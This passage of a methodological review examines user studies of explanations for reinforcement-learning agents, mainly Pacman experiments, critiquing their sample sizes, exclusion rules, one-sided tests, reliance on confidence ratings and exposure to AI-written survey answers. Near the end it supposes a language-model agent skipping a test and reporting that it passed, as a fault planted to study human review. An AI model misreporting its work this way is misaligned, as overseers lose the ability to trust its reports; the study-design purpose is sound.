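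But the tasks removed many factors that make reliance differ from expectations elsewhere. Participants could not refuse both agents or play themselves. Using an agent took no effort, and a bad choice cost them at most 10 cents. The premise could hold in these tasks without holding for a driver who expects a car to drive adequately but still prefers to steer.

Neither research team reported whether the people who described the agents best also made the best choices between them. Group averages cannot show this. In the saliency-map experiment, for example, important moments could have helped some people describe the agents and others choose between them. Comparing people within the same group would be a simple check, although three or five choices per person give only a rough measure of individual performance.

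### Were five choices too few?

Another possibility is that the counterfactual explanations did improve trust, but the experiment was too small to detect it. The researchers planned for 28 people per group, which would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. They would often have missed a smaller difference.

A score out of five also depends a lot on luck. Suppose people choose correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent of the time with one. The table shows the estimated chance that an experiment with 30 people in one group and 23 in the other would detect the improvement, using a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level.

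| Choices per person | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 53% |
| 10 | About 78% |
| 20 | About 96% |

These figures assume that everyone in a group is equally good at choosing. People differ, so the real chances would be lower. With five choices, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points.

However, the new-method group did slightly worse than the control group. On the same assumptions, a p-value of .852 corresponds to about 6 percentage points fewer correct choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 18 points fewer to 6 points more. This rough calculation suggests that the small number of choices could hide a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Important moments had raised correct choices by 16 points in the saliency-map experiment, and an improvement of that size would probably have been visible here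 too.

Asking more questions about the same three agents would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not show whether people can judge agents in general. A participant who thinks that survival brings points would make the same mistake in every question about the Fear-ghost agent's score. If the researchers had trained agents whose scores rose with their survival times, the same belief would have led participants to the right answers, and their trust would have looked well placed. A better test would include several agents that live long and score well and several that live long and score badly.

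## Why confidence and satisfaction do not show understanding

In the counterfactual experiment, the researchers knew that understanding had improved because they marked participants' answers against a key. Asking participants whether they understood would have been easier. Many studies do this, and some treat the replies as evidence that an explanation works. Participants typically report one or more of four things.

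| Report | Typical question | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure are you of this answer? | Showing whether people know when they are right, if researchers also mark the answer |
| Sense of understanding | How well do you understand the agent's goal? | Showing how far people overrate their understanding, if researchers also test it |
| Ease | How easy was it to identify the goal? | Finding explanations that people may not bother to use |
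| Satisfaction | How satisfying is this explanation? | Finding faults of presentation and judging whether people would want the explanation |

People can find an explanation more satisfying without finding it easier to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, gave people circular explanations, such as that crushing candy can produce light because the candy is crushed. Adding jargon about charged leptons and electromagnetic waves raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5, although people did not find the explanations any more comprehensible. Invented scientific words, which could not have taught anyone anything, also raised satisfaction. Readers seem to have assumed that the jargon filled the gap in the explanation. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, so the danger of being misled by it is greatest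 when an explanation has little content.

### Four goals and four explanations

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* compared participants' reports with their accuracy. The researchers trained four Ms Pacman agents. One earned a point for each dot it ate, and another for each power pill or blue ghost. The third earned half a point per time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point per time step, so it did best by dying quickly.

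The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. For each question, participants saw a game state and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. They answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, then rated that type from 1 to 5. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

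| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A video of the agent playing on from a similar state in its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence stating the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
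| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Similar examples came first on every measure, but participants' ratings did not reliably predict accuracy for the other explanations. Expected rewards came second for accuracy and last on every rating. Participants thought the next-action sentence helped them understand the goal almost as well as the videos did, although they were right only about half as often with the sentence.

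Saliency maps seem to have led people to particular wrong answers. The most common answer was wrong for all four agents. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of the 100 answers were that it was trying to eat dots.

### Which explanations beat guessing?

According to the paper's abstract, only one explanation achieved better than random accuracy "for the tested goals". There were 400 answers for each explanation, so the standard error for pure guessing is:

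√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

About 95 per cent of the time, 400 random guesses would produce a score between 20.8 and 29.2 per cent. The results for next actions and saliency maps fall within this range, but the result for expected rewards was 4.6 standard errors above chance. The abstract is therefore right only if it means that one explanation produced above-chance results for every goal.

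Most of the advantage of expected rewards came from the agent that was trying to die, which participants could recognise by the minus signs in its rewards. They identified that goal 50.5 per cent of the time and the other three about 30 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. With the next-action sentence, participants did best on the survival goal, at 46.5 per cent. But they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have been right about 36 per cent of the time on that goal even if they had ignored the explanation.

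The standard error is also accurate only if the answers were independent. Each person gave four answers per explanation, and someone who misread the reward chart once would probably misread it again. At the extreme, each person would get all four right or all four wrong, and the 400 answers would count as only 100 independent ones. The standard error would then double to 4.3 points, and the score for expected rewards would still be 2.3 standard errors above chance.

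The real overlap was probably much smaller. If everyone had an independent 35 per cent chance of getting each expected-rewards question right, about 18 people would get none right and 13 would get at least three. In fact, 13 got none right and 9 got at least three, so the scores were no more spread out than chance would produce. Five people answered each version of a question, which could make the answers less independent, but the published totals do not show by how much.

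### Confidence against accuracy

The next table shows how often participants were right at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Similar example | Expected rewards | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
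| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

With the next-action sentence, participants were very confident of 48 answers and got 10 of them (20.8 per cent) right. The researchers conclude that accuracy fell as confidence rose for this explanation, but the evidence is weak. Only nine answers were very unconfident, accuracy was almost the same at the three middle levels, and random guessing would get about 12 of the 48 right. The safer conclusion is that confidence did not predict accuracy here. Participants were confident or very confident of 220 of their 400 answers, and only 28 per cent of those were right.

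Confidence was more informative with similar examples. Excluding the five very unconfident answers, accuracy rose from 31 to 60 per cent as confidence increased. The usefulness of confidence as a signal can therefore depend on the explanation, and researchers cannot tell whether it is useful without marking the answers.

Words such as "confident" also make it hard to measure overconfidence precisely, because nobody has defined how often a confident answer should be right. Researchers could instead ask participants to estimate the percentage chance that each answer is correct. If someone's estimates average 70 per cent but only 30 per cent of their answers are right, they are overconfident by 40 percentage points.

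The researchers also found no correlation between most overall ratings of an explanation and individual participants' accuracy. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. With three of the four explanations, participants' scores varied about as much as they would if everyone had the same chance of being right. Differences between people would then be mostly luck, which no rating could predict. The survey also had no attention checks after the introductory questions, and people who clicked through carelessly would have weakened any correlation. The comparison between explanations is more convincing because it uses 400 answers per explanation, whereas each participant's accuracy is based on only four.

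### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of many things besides AI. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
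2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. Later researchers put the drop at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

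Psychologists disagree about the cause. One proposal is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. This could easily happen with a reward-decomposition display. A viewer who sees bars for pills, ghosts and dying knows what the agent takes into account, but may not notice that they cannot predict its moves.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion in people using a machine-learning system that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with coloured shading to show how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part supervised by video call, and 107 online unsupervised. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

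| Average rating after | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output in a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made participants in the unsupervised group feel that they understood the system better. But in the test, they answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before the explanations.

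Writing an account significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, where 19 of 40 people reduced theirs. Supervised participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the others, so they may have tried harder and noticed more gaps. The two groups also came from different populations, and people may be more modest when someone is watching. Asking for an explanation does not reliably correct overconfidence, especially in the quick online studies common in this field.

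When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap in their knowledge. In experiments reported in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, people who explained helicopters or zippers also lowered their ratings for speedometers, which they had not explained. The illusion of understanding disappeared in one version of the experiment that included common procedures.

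### When to ask for a rating

Because of these findings, the order of questions matters in a retrospection task. A rating collected straight after the clips records a first impression. If participants describe the agent first, the rating also reflects how hard they found it to explain what they understood. Huber and colleagues collected confidence ratings alongside the descriptions, so comparing them with ratings from a study without a description task would be misleading.

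If researchers want only one rating of understanding, they should usually ask for it after participants have tried to describe how the agent behaves, because by then they may have noticed what they cannot explain. Asking both before and after would show how much the attempt changed their minds. But people may repeat their first rating to appear consistent, so it would help to have some participants give only the second. Either way, participants should give their ratings before they learn their marks. In Chromik and colleagues' study, learning the marks caused the largest drop in the unsupervised group, and a rating given after that partly reflects the test score.

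The wording of the task also matters. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) found that people became less sure they understood a policy after explaining in detail how it worked, but not after listing reasons for their opinion of it. By analogy, asking participants to explain how the agent chooses between a pill and a ghost should reveal more gaps in their understanding than asking why they think it plays well.

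Ratings of understanding can also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce its behaviour. If asked whether they understand "how the agent works", a Pacman player might say yes because they know the game. It would be better to ask how well they could explain the way this agent chooses its moves.

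### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Ratings measure opinions, which may depend on who the participants are and how the researchers phrase each question. A high rating also does not show that an explanation serves its purpose, such as helping a developer find a fault. Ratings do not measure what Gyevnar and Towers call "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour.

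That definition also needs a way to tell whether behaviour has improved, because a misleading explanation can make it worse. Most of the measures they propose provide this by having a right answer or a score. For debugging, these include the prediction and goal-identification tasks described earlier. For people working alongside agents, researchers can measure how well the team completes its task, or how often its members get in each other's way. In one of their examples, a soldier protecting a villager stays so close that the villager cannot farm. An explanation of the soldier's plans might let both do their jobs.

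Objective measures have weaknesses too. A team may do well without using the explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a baseline group that receives none. They suggest that plainly stating the agent's next action could sometimes serve as the baseline instead. If so, the saliency maps in the goal-identification study did no better than the baseline. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend recording how long people take, but warn that these times are very noisy. In the goal-identification study, people who took longer overall tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.33.

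Ratings are still useful, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, however much it would help them. Researchers can also compare confidence ratings with accuracy scores to detect overconfidence. Two groups might both identify 30 per cent of an agent's goals, with one group aware that it is guessing and the other certain that it is right. The second group is more likely to act on its mistakes.

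### When an objective task is the wrong one

A task can have right answers and still poorly predict how people will use an AI system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with pictures of 24 meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

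In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would use the AI to make. In the second experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendations and made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them also saw explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
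| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Average trust (similar meals, ingredients) | 3.55, 3.40 | 3.44, 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake (similar meals, ingredients) | 40%, 41% | 63%, 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the similar meals and trusted them more, while those who made their own decisions favoured the ingredient lists. The proxy task results also did not indicate that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

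The second experiment is also evidence against relying on trust ratings. Participants trusted the ingredient lists more than the other type of explanation, but were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when shown the lists. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types. Participants who saw explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, about the same as if they had accepted every recommendation.

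Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks produced different results because they required different amounts of attention. People have to think about the AI to predict its decision, but they can judge a meal by glancing at the recommendation and ignoring the explanation. They may then favour an explanation that looks competent without checking it.

A retrospection task directs attention to the agent, much as a proxy task does. Someone who uses an explanation to describe a car's strategy accurately might never look at the same explanation on the dashboard while driving.

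Even thinking aloud may change how people use an explanation. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions about the meals, eight preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students, so this is only suggestive. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same decisions and asking only half of them to think aloud.

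## Faults of design and analysis that distort the results

An experiment with a suitable task and a sound answer key can still give a misleading result if its groups differ in more than the explanation they saw, or if its statistical tests can detect only the outcome the researchers hoped for. Several such faults occur in the two Pacman experiments that measured understanding and trust together. They are easy to find because the researchers described their methods in detail.

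### Which clips participants see

The choice of states to show with an explanation can change the result. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, adding maps to likely moments lowered the average object score by 0.77 points, while adding them to important moments raised it by 0.05. A team that used only likely moments might have reported that maps confuse people, while one that used only important moments would have reported no effect.

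This contrast may be partly luck. The published confidence intervals imply that the gap of 0.82 points has a standard error of about 0.57, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. But when Huber and colleagues compare their results with the strategy-game experiment, where maps did somewhat better, they also suspect that the choice of states made a difference. Anderson and colleagues had picked meaningful decision points by hand for that experiment.

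Researchers who pick states by hand may choose ones that suit their explanation. *GANterfactual-RL* avoided this by using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select the states and showing the same ones to every group. Its results could still depend on those particular states. If one of an agent's five pictures happened to be unusually revealing, testing 300 people would make the average for those five pictures more precise but give no information about any others. Researchers can address this by using the same rule to draw several sets of states, randomly assigning participants to the sets and comparing the results.

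Researchers also have to remove clues that make the explanation unnecessary. If the game score is visible, participants can use it to compare two agents. Every group may then choose correctly, and a useful explanation will appear useless. The score can also mislead participants, since a clip from late in a game shows a higher score than one from the start, whichever agent plays better. Huber and colleagues blacked out the score, and *GANterfactual-RL* cropped out both the score and the number of lives left. Asking pilot participants how they made their choices is a good way to find clues the researchers missed.

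### How participants read the material

People come to the task with ideas about what a sensible player would do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* shows how strongly this can affect the answers. Participants who saw only the agent's next move favoured some goals over others, although each was correct equally often:

| Goal | Times correct | Times chosen |
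|---|---|---|
| Survive | 100 | 144 |
| Eat dots | 100 | 111 |
| Lose a life | 100 | 86 |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 100 | 59 |

The researchers suspect that participants preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots. If the study had tested only the agent that tries to survive, telling participants its next move would have looked helpful. Including agents with odd goals guards against this mistake, as does reporting how often participants chose each answer.

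Participants can also misread the display. Pilot participants in Huber and colleagues' study mistook scattered attention for skill, and one person in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an AI that "'looked' around more at the board". A quiz before the main task should ask people to interpret an example, because someone can know what the green areas are and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Pilot participants also complained that the videos flickered, because the Atari version of Pacman does not draw every object in every frame. The researchers merged neighbouring frames, which reduced the flicker but let red pellets show through blue ghosts.

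Some participants do not look at the material. Huber and colleagues chose not to force participants to watch the videos, reasoning that people inclined to skip them would press play and ignore the videos anyway. Instead, they scored viewing behavior. Pausing a video or watching it to the end counted as one point, and never playing it counted as minus one. They excluded anyone with fewer points than there were videos, removing 5 people from the retrospection task and 11 from the comparison task. Some participants stopped watching only after the retrospection task, so a trust task at the end of a long session may get less careful answers than the task before it.

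### Excluding people after assignment

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but removing people afterwards can undo this. Huber and colleagues' exclusion rule applied to all four groups, because all of them had videos to watch. *GANterfactual-RL* recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who gave nonsensical written answers, took considerably less time than average, or never looked at any of the altered pictures. The control group had no altered pictures, so nobody in it could be excluded for the last reason. The control group kept all 30 people, while the older-method group kept 28 and the new-method group kept 23.

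A rule like this can make an explanation seem to have an effect when it has none. In the invented example below, each group has 20 careful people and 10 careless ones, and their scores depend only on how careful they are, not on the explanation.

| | Control group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 20 careful people | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Average score of the 10 careless people | 0.30 | 0.30 |
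| Average of everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Careless people excluded for ignoring the explanation | 0 | 7 |
| Average of those who remain | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Excluding participants who ignored the explanation removes most of the careless people from the explanation group. The control group had just as many careless people, but they remain because they had no explanation to ignore. The explanation group then seems to understand the agents better only because of the exclusion.

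The paper does not report how many people each rule excluded from the real experiment, but we can work out a worst case. If all seven people missing from the new-method group had scored zero, that group's average would have fallen from 1.65 to 1.27, still well above the control group's 0.80. If the two people missing from the older-method group had also scored zero, that group's average would have fallen from 1.18 to 1.10, and the new method's lead over the older one would have shrunk from 0.47 points to 0.16. The exclusions therefore cannot explain the whole improvement over the control group, but they might explain much of the difference between the two methods.

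Losing careless people is unlikely to explain why trust did not improve. It should have helped the new-method group choose agents too, yet that group still did no better than the control group.

The usual remedy, which comes from medical trials, is to analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned. The result then includes people who ignored the explanation, so it will understate how much the explanation helps those who read it. But this figure is often more useful to a designer, whose users may ignore the explanation too. Researchers can report both figures. They can also screen out careless people before assigning anyone to a group, or give the control group an equivalent task. For example, if the control group had been given a slider that faded each picture into the next frame of the game, its members could have broken the same rule as the others.

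Small groups can also differ by chance. In *GANterfactual-RL*, the new-method group had the most positive attitude to AI and the control group the least positive, which could affect satisfaction ratings and choices of agent. Reporting such differences before and after exclusions would help show whether the exclusions caused them.

### Tests that look in only one direction

When the result of a one-sided test goes against the researchers' prediction, the p-value rises towards 1. We can then estimate what other tests would have shown:

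p for the opposite direction ≈ 1 − p

two-sided p ≈ 2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p

*GANterfactual-RL* states that its tests were one-sided. Huber and colleagues don't say whether their Mann-Whitney test was one-sided, but their p-values show that it was. They report a p-value of .008 for the effect of important moments on the object score. Their test statistic corresponds to about .009 if the test was one-sided and .018 if it was two-sided. A two-sided test would also not have given the .965 they report for the effect of maps on likely moments, because the averages were far apart.

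| Comparison | Prediction | Reported p | p for the opposite | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score, likely moments with and without maps | Maps help | .965 | .035 | .07 |
| Understanding, older counterfactuals and none | None is better | .953 | .047 | .09 |
| Satisfaction, older counterfactuals and none | None is better | .004 | .996 | .008 |
| Satisfaction, new counterfactuals and none | Counterfactuals are better | .996 | .004 | .008 |

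Participants rated their satisfaction after the understanding task. Those who saw no explanation were more satisfied than those who saw either kind of counterfactual, and the evidence was about equally strong in both cases. But the researchers had predicted this only for the older method, so they reported a significant difference for that method and said of their own only that participants "were not more satisfied". A reader could easily miss that participants probably liked the researchers' own method less than having no explanation.

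The p-values for the opposite direction are not ordinary significant results, because nobody planned to test whether saliency maps do harm. The question arises only because the average fell. Someone who looks for an effect in whichever direction the data point is running a two-sided test, so the fair p-value for harm is about .07. Even this is too low if the reader has picked the most striking result from a long list. The finding is a good reason to test for harm in a new experiment, but it is too weak to establish that the maps caused any.

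Two-sided tests are usually the better choice for studies of explanations, because an explanation can easily confuse people. Publishing the size of every difference with a confidence interval, including differences opposite to the prediction, would also let readers judge the results themselves.

### Too many tests

Huber and colleagues' main table of results contains 17 p-values, five of them below .05. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be:

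1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58

The paper mentions no correction for this. A common one, Holm's method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, stopping at the first result above .05. Applied to the eight comparisons of scores in the two tasks, it gives:

| Effect of important moments on | Reported p | Multiplied by | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
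| Object score, with maps | .000033 | 8 | .0003 |
| Object score, without maps | .008 | 7 | .056 |
| Choice of agent, without maps | .014 | 6 | .084 |

Only the top result remains significant after correction. If we instead correct each task separately, with four tests in each, the object score without maps is also significant (.024), but the choice of agent still falls just short (.056). Because significance depends on which tests we group together, researchers should choose the grouping before they see the data. They can also name one main outcome for each task, which needs much less correction.

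Important moments probably help people choose between agents. The researchers had predicted this, and Amir and Amir had found similar effects in their experiments. But the evidence from this experiment is weaker than one would expect from a p-value of .014.

A related mistake is to infer that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Clips of important moments improved the choice of agent by 0.47 correct choices among people without maps and by 0.18 among people with maps, and only the first improvement was significant. The difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.30, so the two improvements may well be the same size. To claim that maps change the effect of the clips, researchers would have to test that difference directly.

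### Too few people and too few questions

*GANterfactual-RL* planned to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which it took from similar earlier experiments and calls a medium effect. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting differences of various sizes with a Mann-Whitney test.

| True difference (standard deviations) | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
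|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 184 |

Even after one group lost seven people, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 stayed just under 80 per cent, because the control group kept all its members. The bias from the exclusions is a bigger concern than the smaller sample.

Basing the sample size on earlier results also tends to produce experiments that are too small. With the planned 28 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be significant on a one-sided test. If the true difference is 0.3, the experiment will detect it about 30 per cent of the time, and each time it will overstate the difference by about half or more. A second team that plans its experiment around the published figure will recruit too few people. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would make the explanation worth using.

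Asking too few questions makes each person's score imprecise. In the goal-identification study, each person answered only four questions about each type of explanation, which the researchers regret. They suggest asking five or six, or showing each person only three types of explanation and asking ten or twelve questions about each. For someone with a 35 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of their score is about 24 percentage points with four questions and 14 with twelve. The researchers would also add attention checks throughout the survey.

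### Answers written by AI

A description of an agent's strategy is only useful if the participant wrote it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested how often participants submit answers they didn't write by giving 250 people in the US a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They logged copying and pasting, and flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as often as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

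These groups were small, and the researchers could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not have been independent. Even so, the difference between the platforms is very large. Huber and colleagues, Septon and colleagues and *GANterfactual-RL* all recruited through Mechanical Turk. The 2021 study predates ChatGPT, but anyone repeating it on that platform now would have reason to worry that participants were using AI to answer.

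Answers written by a chatbot may be hard to spot from their scores. Suppose a chatbot that has seen none of the clips writes that every agent avoids ghosts, eats power pills and chases blue ghosts. Under Huber and colleagues' scoring, this description would earn 2 points for the Fear-ghosts agent, 0 for the Regular agent and −1 for the Power pill agent. The total of 1 is not far below the average of 1.50 for people who watched important moments without maps. In Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the other answers. A scoring system that adds a point for every correct idea could reward this breadth.

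AI-written answers make real differences between groups look smaller if they are equally common in every group and unrelated to the clips. If AI wrote one in five answers, the measured difference would be 20 per cent smaller than the true one, and the experiment would need about 56 per cent more people to detect it equally often.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared workers' donated ChatGPT histories with records of their 712,930 submissions on one high-quality platform. AI had helped with only 1 per cent of submissions, and the rate had not detectably risen in more than three years. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because people who donate their histories may be more honest than average and the comparison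 would miss help from other chatbots. The figure also covers studies of all kinds, so the rate for written descriptions could be higher. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, which would tend to make the figure too high for workers in general.

Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves could become a greater problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8 per cent of data-quality checks in 6,000 trials. This shows what such a program can do, but Guntuku's data are better evidence of what participants actually do. Platforms have responded with their own checks. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers get double the cost of any submission that the company's bot checks flag, but the guarantee is not evidence of how many automated submissions those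 checks miss.

No single precaution is enough. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data but that no one method reliably identifies them. Some popular methods may not work at all:

- **Speed.** Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who had collected free text online, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers. Of these, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower than the rest, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6.
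- **Blocking paste.** When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.
- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group of 50 on Prolific who received this request. With only four people flagged in the comparison group, the difference could be chance, but the request costs nothing.
- **Comprehension questions.** These still seem useful. Only 67 per cent of the people Xu and Malkin flagged passed one, compared with 91 per cent of the others, although chatbots can answer such questions easily. Perhaps people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

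Logging pasted text, with participants' consent, is probably the best starting point for a retrospection task. Researchers can also ask about a detail of a particular clip, or have people record a spoken answer. Whoever decides which answers to remove should not know which group each answer came from. A confusing explanation may lead more participants to use a chatbot, so removing their answers can bias a comparison in the same way as the exclusions in *GANterfactual-RL*. Researchers should therefore also report the number removed from each group.

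### From small games to long tasks

Few methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents have been tested in user studies. The share was 23 per cent in Saulières's review, which covers work up to 2024, and 22 per cent (16 of 74 papers) in an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues that the goal-identification paper cites. Explainable AI as a whole has similar problems. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) examined 128 papers that did test their methods on people. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or relationship to the researchers. Many recruited college students, who may have little in common with the intended users.

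The agents also differ from many that people now supervise. Some language-model agents work for hours on tasks such as writing software, and results from Pacman probably would not predict how well people understand them. Huber and colleagues drew their summaries from recordings of 10,000 steps, or about 22 minutes at the speed of the videos. Five three-second clips covered roughly 1 per cent of that. Five clips of that length would cover less than 0.1 per cent of a six-hour task, so the choice of clips would probably matter even more.

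Choosing which moments to show participants would also be harder with a language model that writes text and runs commands, because HIGHLIGHTS needs a Q-value for each possible action and such a model does not normally provide one. The consequences of an action may also be invisible. A viewer can see a ghost catch Pacman, but participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed silent defects in an agent's program. A language-model agent can also describe its own work in fluent prose, which participants could repeat without checking. This is more tempting than copying labels from a reward-bar display.

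The methods should transfer better than the results. Researchers could plant a known fault in the record of a long task, such as an agent skipping a test and reporting that it passed. They could then show every group excerpts chosen by the same rule, ask what the agent did and whether to accept its work, and compare the answers with the record. The participants should be people who would supervise such an agent, because crowdworkers can learn the rules of Pacman in a few minutes but not how to review software.

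### A reporting checklist

A report of a retrospection or trust study should include:

- the number of people recruited, assigned to each group, excluded from each group under each rule, and analysed
- the main results for everyone assigned, alongside the results after exclusions
- the rule for choosing states or clips, whether all groups saw the same ones, and how many different sets there were
- the clips, instructions and explanations exactly as participants saw them, with a note of anything hidden, such as the score
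- how participants practised reading the display, and how many misread it
- the answer key and scoring rules, and when the researchers wrote them
- the number of agents and of questions per person, with separate results for each agent and question
- how often participants chose each possible answer, including the wrong ones
- the main outcome and the planned tests, with their direction, their number and any correction, and a link to the plan if the researchers registered it in advance
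- the size of every difference with a confidence interval, whichever way it went
- the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, and why that size matters
- the recruitment platform and dates, the precautions against AI-written answers, and the number of suspected cases in each group
- who the participants were, and how they resemble or differ from the people who would use the agent
- the anonymised answers, so that others can score them again
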